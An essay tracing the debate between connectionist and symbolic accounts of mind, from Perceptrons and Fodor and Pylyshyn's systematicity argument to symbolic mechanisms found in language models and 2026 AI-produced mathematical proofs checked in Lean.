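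Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) probably did more to justify the move away from neural networks than to cause it. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the usual story, in which the book stopped research on neural networks for fifteen years, is too simple. Researchers already knew about the limits of a single trainable layer, and many had moved to symbolic AI before the book came out. Others kept working on networks in the 1970s, with less money and attention. Minsky and Papert themselves maintained in 1988 that progress had stopped before the book appeared, for lack of theory.

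### Learning without rules

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train the middle layers of a network, which Paul Werbos and others had worked out earlier. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight w makes a small change in the total error E. Working back from the output, one can calculate how fast E changes with each weight, and then adjust them all:

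new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this thousands of times usually makes the error small.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained one of their networks on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin's aunt is Jennifer". A logicist would write down who is whose parent, add a rule that a parent's sister is an aunt, and deduce the rest. The network instead learned from 100 of the facts and got the other four right. Some of its middle units came to respond to a person's generation and others to the branch of the family, although neither was given in the input. Four facts are a very small test, but the network generalised to them without storing a rule about aunts.

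In 1988 Paul Smolensky, an American cognitive scientist, argued that symbols and rules describe a neural network only approximately, as Newton's laws describe objects that really obey quantum mechanics. His example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, its answers agree exactly with Ohm's law, so an observer might think it contains the law. If time is short, it settles on the best compromise it can find, which Ohm's law does not predict. It does the same if the question is contradictory, whereas a formal system with contradictory premises can prove any statement.

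Smolensky allowed that people also follow explicit rules, especially when learning something, but he held that an intuitive process carries out most cognition. His view is close to Dreyfus's account of skill.

### "John loves Mary"

Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the main reply in the same year, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They pointed out that Smolensky's units still stand for things, so his theory has representations as theirs does, only finer-grained ones. The two sides disagree instead over whether representations have parts, and whether mental processes respond to how the parts fit together.

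Their best-known argument starts from what they call the systematicity of thought. We don't find people who can think that John loves Mary but cannot think that Mary loves John. The classical view explains this by treating the first thought as an inner sentence built from JOHN, LOVES and MARY, so anyone who can build it has the parts and the method for building the second.

A network with a single unit for each whole thought could have a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". If it instead has separate units for John, loving and Mary, both thoughts activate the same three units, so the network can't represent who loves whom. One can add units for "John as lover" and "Mary as beloved", but nothing about networks requires a network with these units to have one for "Mary as lover" too.

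Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same point about inference. A logical rule lets you infer A from any sentence of the form "A and B". In a network, the strength of the connection from "A and B" to A depends on how often the two have occurred together, so a network might infer A from "A and B" but fail to infer C from "C and D".

Fodor and Pylyshyn also based an argument on memory. One can give a Turing machine more tape without changing its rules, whereas adding units to a network changes the network. They concluded that networks can't explain why people can, in principle, understand endlessly many sentences. Rumelhart and his colleague James McClelland denied that people have this ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". This is a poor reply, because a person with pencil and paper can work the sentence out.

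Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that the brain might be a network that implements a symbol system, just as relays can implement an adding machine. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a language of thought out of units, they have no alternative to Fodor's theory.

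### Replies

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists rejected the challenge because they did not think the alleged regularities were genuine, while others, including Smolensky, tried to meet it. Smolensky represented each person and each role by a list of numbers, multiplied each person's list by the list for that person's role, and added the results. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the lover's role be (1, 1) and the beloved's (1, −1). Multiplying each number for the person by each number for the role gives four numbers.

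| | Numbers |
|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Mary as beloved | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| **"John loves Mary" (sum)** | 2, 0, 0, 2 |
| Mary as lover | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| John as beloved | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| **"Mary loves John" (sum)** | 2, 0, 0, −2 |

The two thoughts now differ, and their parts can be recovered even though none of the four numbers stands for John. Adding the first two numbers, and separately the last two, gives a pair that identifies the lover. For "John loves Mary" the pair is (2, 2), which is twice John, and for "Mary loves John" it is (2, −2), which is twice Mary.

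Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that in Smolensky's scheme, John is not really a part of the thought that John loves Mary. A written sentence contains its words, but in the scheme the words can only be reconstructed, and they argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything. They also complained that the scheme permits systematic minds without requiring them. This second complaint is stronger, but it also applies to the classical view. An inner language whose only rule is that a sentence consists of JOHN LOVES followed by a name would be a good symbol system, but it could not express "Mary loves John". The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pressed this point in the 1990s. To explain systematicity, both sides have to add an assumption about how the mind is set up.

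Part of the dispute is about how people behave. *Systematicity* reports psychological evidence that people do generalise from structure alone. In simulations, two common types of network did not match this behaviour, but networks based on products like Smolensky's did. Several other models appeared, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

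### Testing it on trained networks

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument experimentally. They wrote 20,910 commands in a small artificial language, such as "walk left twice", and trained networks to translate them into sequences of actions. The table shows the best results on commands left out of training.

| Commands left out | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8 |
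| Those needing the longest action sequences | 20.8 |
| Combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3 |
| Combinations containing "jump" | 1.2 |

In the last test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A child who knew all these would have no trouble with "jump twice", but the network did poorly. It did much better with "turn left", because turning left was also part of other commands in its training, such as "walk left". The results strongly supported Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of neural networks.

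Five years later, in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni reported a network that did far better. They first tested 25 people, who had to work out from a few examples that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "fep" "three times", and therefore that "wif fep" means three green circles. People answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a standard network on a long series of such tasks, changing the words' meanings from task to task so that memorising them was useless. The network matched the people, scoring 82.4 per cent. It also made similar mistakes, but this means little because its training included people's typical mistakes.

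The same type of training cut errors on the "jump" test to below 1 per cent, though the network still got all the longest sequences wrong. So practice can produce one sort of systematicity without anyone building it in. Fodor would answer that he wanted to know why minds *have* to be systematic, and that a network which needs the right training doesn't have to be. That is true, but it's far from obvious that people would be systematic without practice either.

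### Variables inside language models

Researchers have since looked inside trained networks for something like symbols. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the language model Llama3-70B infers abstract rules and found three stages. Early parts of the model convert words into variables based on how the words relate to one another, middle parts predict the next variable, and later parts retrieve the word that the variable stands for.

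Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see where symbolic mechanisms come from. Each problem gives an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and then the start of a second example to complete. After "fox pen pen", for instance, "cup hat" should be followed by "hat". Some parts of the first layer responded to whether the third word had role A or B, whatever the word was.

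To check whether the network used this role, Li and Webb averaged its activity at the third word over many ABA examples and did the same for ABB. Then, in a new ABA problem, they subtracted the first average and added the second. If the network relies on the role, it should now answer as if the pattern were ABB. They called the share of problems in which this happened the flip rate.

The flip rate depended mostly on how varied the training was:

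- With 200 training examples it was near zero, and from 100,000 upwards it was 100 per cent.
- With 100 different words and two patterns it was 5 per cent, and with ten patterns it was 95 per cent.
- When every word could play either role it was 98 per cent. When half the words had only ever been A and the rest only B, it was near zero.

The last type of network closely resembles the one Fodor and Pylyshyn described, since it learns which words go with which roles. With a small vocabulary, it also failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles, but networks trained on a larger vocabulary succeeded.

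Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer, the standard design for language models, that might have favoured symbols, but the flip rate stayed between about 90 and 100 per cent. The mechanism even appeared in multilayer perceptrons, an extension of the perceptron that Minsky and Papert had suspected would be sterile.

A defender of the classical view can claim these results as support, since the networks that generalised well seem to have ended up with variables. I think this claim is half right.

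These variables emerged without anyone designing them in, and whether a network develops them depends on its training data. Three-word patterns are also much simpler than sentences with nested clauses. Having variables doesn't make a model consistently logical, since belief still interfered with nearly half of the harder syllogisms given to a close relative of Llama3-70B.

### Four predictions

Newell and Simon had expected machines to achieve a great deal with rules written by people. In a 1958 paper, quoted in *The Logic Theorist and its children*, they announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". They predicted four developments within ten years. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, thinks Simon first made such predictions in 1956.

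| Prediction for 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Robbins conjecture, 1996; much more important theorems, 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics value | David Cope's programs, by the 1990s |
| Most psychological theories will be programs, or statements about programs | Only partly true even now |

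Deep Blue, which fulfilled the prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion, combined very fast search with knowledge that its designers had put in by hand. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. It beat Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Newell and Simon had been right that good judgement can replace a great deal of search, but AlphaZero acquired its judgement through training.

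Cope's programs recombined fragments of a composer's scores. Beeson reports that even professors of music could not tell the results from music by Mozart, Beethoven and Bach. Imitating Bach is easier than writing something new that critics admire. But Simon had asked only for music of aesthetic value, and Beeson thinks programs met this standard much earlier.

The prediction about psychology is the hardest to judge. By 1968 many psychologists compared the mind to a computer, but few of their theories were programs. Programs have since become common in some parts of psychology, though not always in the form Newell and Simon had in mind. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues adapted a language model to predict about ten million choices that people had made in 160 experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised theories did, but it is not much of a theory itself,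 because nobody can read an explanation off its billions of weights.

### From the Robbins conjecture to local smoothing

The 1996 computer proof of Herbert Robbins's conjecture fits the classical view well. Robbins had asked whether three short equations are enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra. EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, ran for eight days and found a fifteen-line proof that they are. It searched by applying formal rules to equations without using their meaning, much as Robinson's resolution programs did with clauses.

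A few years later, Beeson wrote that a five-hundred-page machine proof of a famous open question was "not imminent". In May 2026 a language model from OpenAI, rather than an improved version of EQP, disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have been accepted by the top mathematics journal if people had produced it without AI.

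By August the model's successors had solved ten major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) noted that they were good at finding counterexamples and could also prove difficult general statements. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among these results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

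The proof of the local smoothing conjecture came less than two weeks later. Waves can focus sharply, as ripples do when they meet at a point. In 1991 the American mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured, roughly, that extreme focusing can't last, so waves are much less focused at a typical moment than at the worst one. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved this for waves in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a new auxiliary differential equation.

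The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

On 19 October OpenAI had the local smoothing proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and it published both versions a week later. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced another result, more closely connected to logic. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method of checking propositional formulas could avoid the exponential growth of truth tables, even for formulas in a simple standard form. The model proved that assumption false, and this proof is also in Lean.

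### A learned search and a formal check

Lean is a formal system in the sense that *Principia* was meant to be, so a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it came from a mathematician, a network or a lucky guess. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in the published papers.

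Hilbert's side of the story is therefore very well supported. Logicians had shown in principle that rules for handling symbols can capture mathematical proof, and machines now do this for some of the hardest proofs. The proofs still need to be checked, however. OpenAI withdrew three of its October proofs and repaired fourteen others.

But a checker checks only the formula it is given. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the October release that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The same issue arose in December, when OpenAI announced a shape that disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while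 the accompanying papers also assert that there are infinitely many. Someone who understands both the formula and the problem has to compare them, because rules about the shapes of symbols cannot do this.

Hilbert also wanted proofs that people could take in, and nobody can take in 13 million lines. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. When AI settled a century-old hypothesis in November, Brumfiel (2026) asked in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone would ever understand the proof.

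Finding the proofs is different from checking them. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the heuristics that guided the Logic Theorist's search, whereas OpenAI's models learned how to search in training, without anyone writing a rule for when to invent an auxiliary differential equation. Turing thought the most important thing for a machine to learn was which rule to apply next, so he would have been less surprised by this than McCarthy.

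Proposing a proof and then testing it is the method Newell and Simon described in 1976, and they never said that heuristics had to be written by hand. But their other claim, that anything generally intelligent is a physical symbol system, looks doubtful if the intelligence lies in a network's weights.

Defenders of the symbolic account could answer that the network doesn't work alone, since a language model reasons by writing out text, often at length, and reading it back. The text consists of symbols, and the model can write more of it without any change to its connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not have this kind of expandable memory. The arrangement resembles the nerve net with a tape that McCulloch and Pitts had mentioned in 1943. The network and its text together may well count as a symbol system.

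In 1986 the connectionists Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton suggested that people do long multiplication by recognising simple patterns, such as 7 × 8, and writing down each result. On their account, the symbols are mainly on the paper, and people learn to reason logically by learning to use symbols that others have invented. This explanation fits both language models and Turing's clerk rather well.

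None of this shows how mathematicians find proofs. A model may reach the same theorem in a quite different way, as Wang's program did in 1958. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results. Researchers have traced variables inside networks that complete three-word patterns, but they are far from explaining how a network came up with a new differential equation.
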